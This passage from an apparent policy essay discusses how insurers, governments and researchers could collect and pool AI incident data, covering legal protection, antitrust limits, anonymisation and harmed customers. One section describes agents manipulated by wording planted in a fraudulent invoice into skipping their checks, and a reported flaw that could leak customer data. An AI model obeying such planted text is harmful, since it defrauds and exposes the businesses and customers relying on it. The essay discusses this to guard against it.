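Under CSIS's proposal, companies on the voluntary track would get less protection than those required to report, even though the voluntary reporters are the ones that need persuading. The FAA could offer pilots a safe harbour because it was the agency that would have punished them, but NIST does not fine retailers for bad refunds, so it has no penalty to waive. It also could not shield reports from a court order without a new law. Congress could fix this by extending the stronger protection to both tracks.

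Trout's team wants insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database, similar to CyberAcuView in cyber insurance, that combines policyholders' data with public reports. Companies already report these losses to their insurers in order to be paid, so they would need no separate reward for reporting. But the database would miss anything policyholders keep from their insurers, and as an industry resource it might not be open to outside researchers.

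The team also recommends a voluntary anonymous database, perhaps at NIST, and mandatory disclosure of severe incidents to cover what insurers miss. Reviewers of their report warned that AI is used in so many industries that detailed reporting could become a heavy burden, especially for deployers. The suggested compromise is to record general categories of failure without industry-specific details. A researcher might then learn that an agent ignored a missing value, but not that the value was a patient's weight.

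Schwarcz and Wolff are less confident in voluntary reporting. They describe a 2012 meeting at which the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance. At the time, officials and companies trusted insurers more than the government to find out which defences worked, but Congress still had to pass CIRCIA ten years later. Schwarcz and Wolff expect data on AI harms to improve "probably only if regulators require it", because companies have strong reasons to hide their failures. They want regulators to start experimenting now with compulsory reports, audits and tests.

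The case for mandatory reporting is strong for serious harm but weaker for small, silent errors, which a regulator would rarely discover. A mandate would also need to limit how claimants could use the reports, or companies might comply by filing only a sentence or two and never write down the cause.

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, proposed a public EU registry of incidents as infrastructure for the insurance market, according to CSIS. Of the four, a public registry would be the most useful to researchers and people who had been harmed, because anyone could search it, but companies would be least willing to report to it. A business facing the 5% risk would do so only if the law required it or the registry withheld the company's name.

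The four approaches could be combined. Governments could require reports of severe incidents, while a neutral host with legal protection collected near misses and small failures. The insurers' database would add what the losses cost.

### Insurers may pool their losses, but do they want to?

Competitors that exchange business data often risk breaking antitrust law. American insurers have more freedom to do so because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it. Congress removed most of this exemption for health insurers in January 2021 but still let them pool data on past losses.

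The exemption does not permit boycotts, as Trout points out. Insurers could pool records showing that deployers without proper logs suffer larger losses, and each could then decide for itself whether to require logs. If they agreed to refuse cover to every business without logs, a court might call that a boycott. Trout and colleagues likewise see antitrust law as an obstacle to agreeing on policy wording and minimum requirements, though not to pooling claims data. An AI developer that added its telemetry to the pool might also fall outside the exemption, since it isn't in the insurance business.

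Much of the system for sharing claims data already exists. ISO, which wrote the standard AI exclusions, has collected American insurers' loss records for decades, with codes for the type of business and the type of loss. Adding a code for AI involvement would let ISO count AI claims across many insurers, provided that adjusters noticed when AI was involved.

The larger obstacle is that sharing helps some insurers much more than others. Suppose one insurer entered the market early and has 600 AI claims, while ten rivals have 40 each. If they pooled all 1,000, the early insurer would have two-thirds more data and each rival would have 25 times as much. The early insurer might join if the rivals paid more for access, or if customers would buy much more cover once prices became reliable.

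Trout's team relies on the second of these. They concede that the best insurers may earn narrower margins, but expect growth in the market to make up for it. They would like reinsurers, trade bodies and regulators to organise the pool. Brokers could also pool claims data, because they handle claims for clients of many insurers. Some major brokers have already begun combining data.

### Is AI failure data less sensitive than cyber data?

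CSIS agrees with Trout's team that AI failure data is less sensitive than cyber data, and concludes that insurers could pool it with fewer safeguards. It gives the examples of reports that an AI system invented a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice.

This is true of error rates. But researchers also need to know why an agent was wrong, and the records that explain the error are more sensitive.

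A criminal gains nothing from a file that records only that the agent approved the fraudulent invoice. But if the file includes the invoice, a criminal can copy the sentence that persuaded the agent to skip its checks and send it to other companies. The same sentence may work on any agent that uses the same model, and perhaps on other models. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. A database of such cases would need much the same protection as a database of software flaws, at least until somebody had fixed the weaknesses.

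Transcripts can also contain personal information. A customer asking a pharmacy's chatbot about a dose might mention an illness, a child's name and a home town, and software that deletes names and account numbers could leave the illness and the town. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers. Reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches.

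Policyholders are easy to identify too. Suppose an insurer has 2,000 AI policyholders and publishes the industry, state and size of each one that makes a claim. With 20 industries, 50 states and five sizes, there are 5,000 combinations, so many policyholders would be the only one with their combination. A former employee or a rival who had heard rumours of the failure could easily find the company's entry.

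Developers' identities are very hard to hide. Three developers supply more than 80% of deployments, so the largest supplies at least 27%, and anyone who guessed its name for every claim would be right about that often without reading the file. Calling the developers A, B and C would not help for long. If claims involving developer B jumped in the same week that one company released a faulty update, readers could tell which company was B.

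A host could publish error rates and general descriptions of causes, and keep transcripts, attack wording and exact model versions in a secure room. It could delete the deployer's name even from the secure records, since researchers rarely need it, but it would have to keep the developer's. Trout's team calls anonymising incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem", which is probably true for the published part. The host would need to protect the secure records by controlling who can see them.

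### What injured people would lose

Confidentiality can deprive people the AI has harmed of compensation. In the first example, cutting the lawsuit risk from 5% to 1% saved the retailer an average of $40,000 that would otherwise have gone to claimants and lawyers. Society loses little if the lawsuits would have been baseless, but if they would have been justified, the data improves at the injured customers' expense.

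However, claimants lose nothing when the law protects a report that would not otherwise have been written. At a 5% risk, the retailer would have stayed silent and its engineer might have written nothing. Claimants lose more when a company would have written the report anyway, perhaps because its insurer was about to pay $1.9 million. This is a reason to protect only analysis that a company prepares for the shared database, as the patient-safety law does for hospitals, and to leave existing records open to the courts.

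Some people think even this is too much secrecy. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of hospitals' mistakes, and the state's supreme court relied on that right in its 2017 ruling. Supporters of the right could fairly say that a patient with permanent injuries should not have to piece together what happened from raw medical notes. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have a similar complaint and probably find thousands of lines of logs even harder to interpret.

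People also need to know that they have been harmed. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot gives 40 customers the wrong dose. One falls ill and makes a claim, and the pharmacy's confidential report mentions the other 39. Researchers could learn from the report while those customers kept taking the wrong dose. Any law that protects such reports should therefore require the pharmacy to warn everyone affected, as data breach laws already do for people whose records have leaked. The warnings would lead to some lawsuits and discourage some reports, but customers could then correct their dose.
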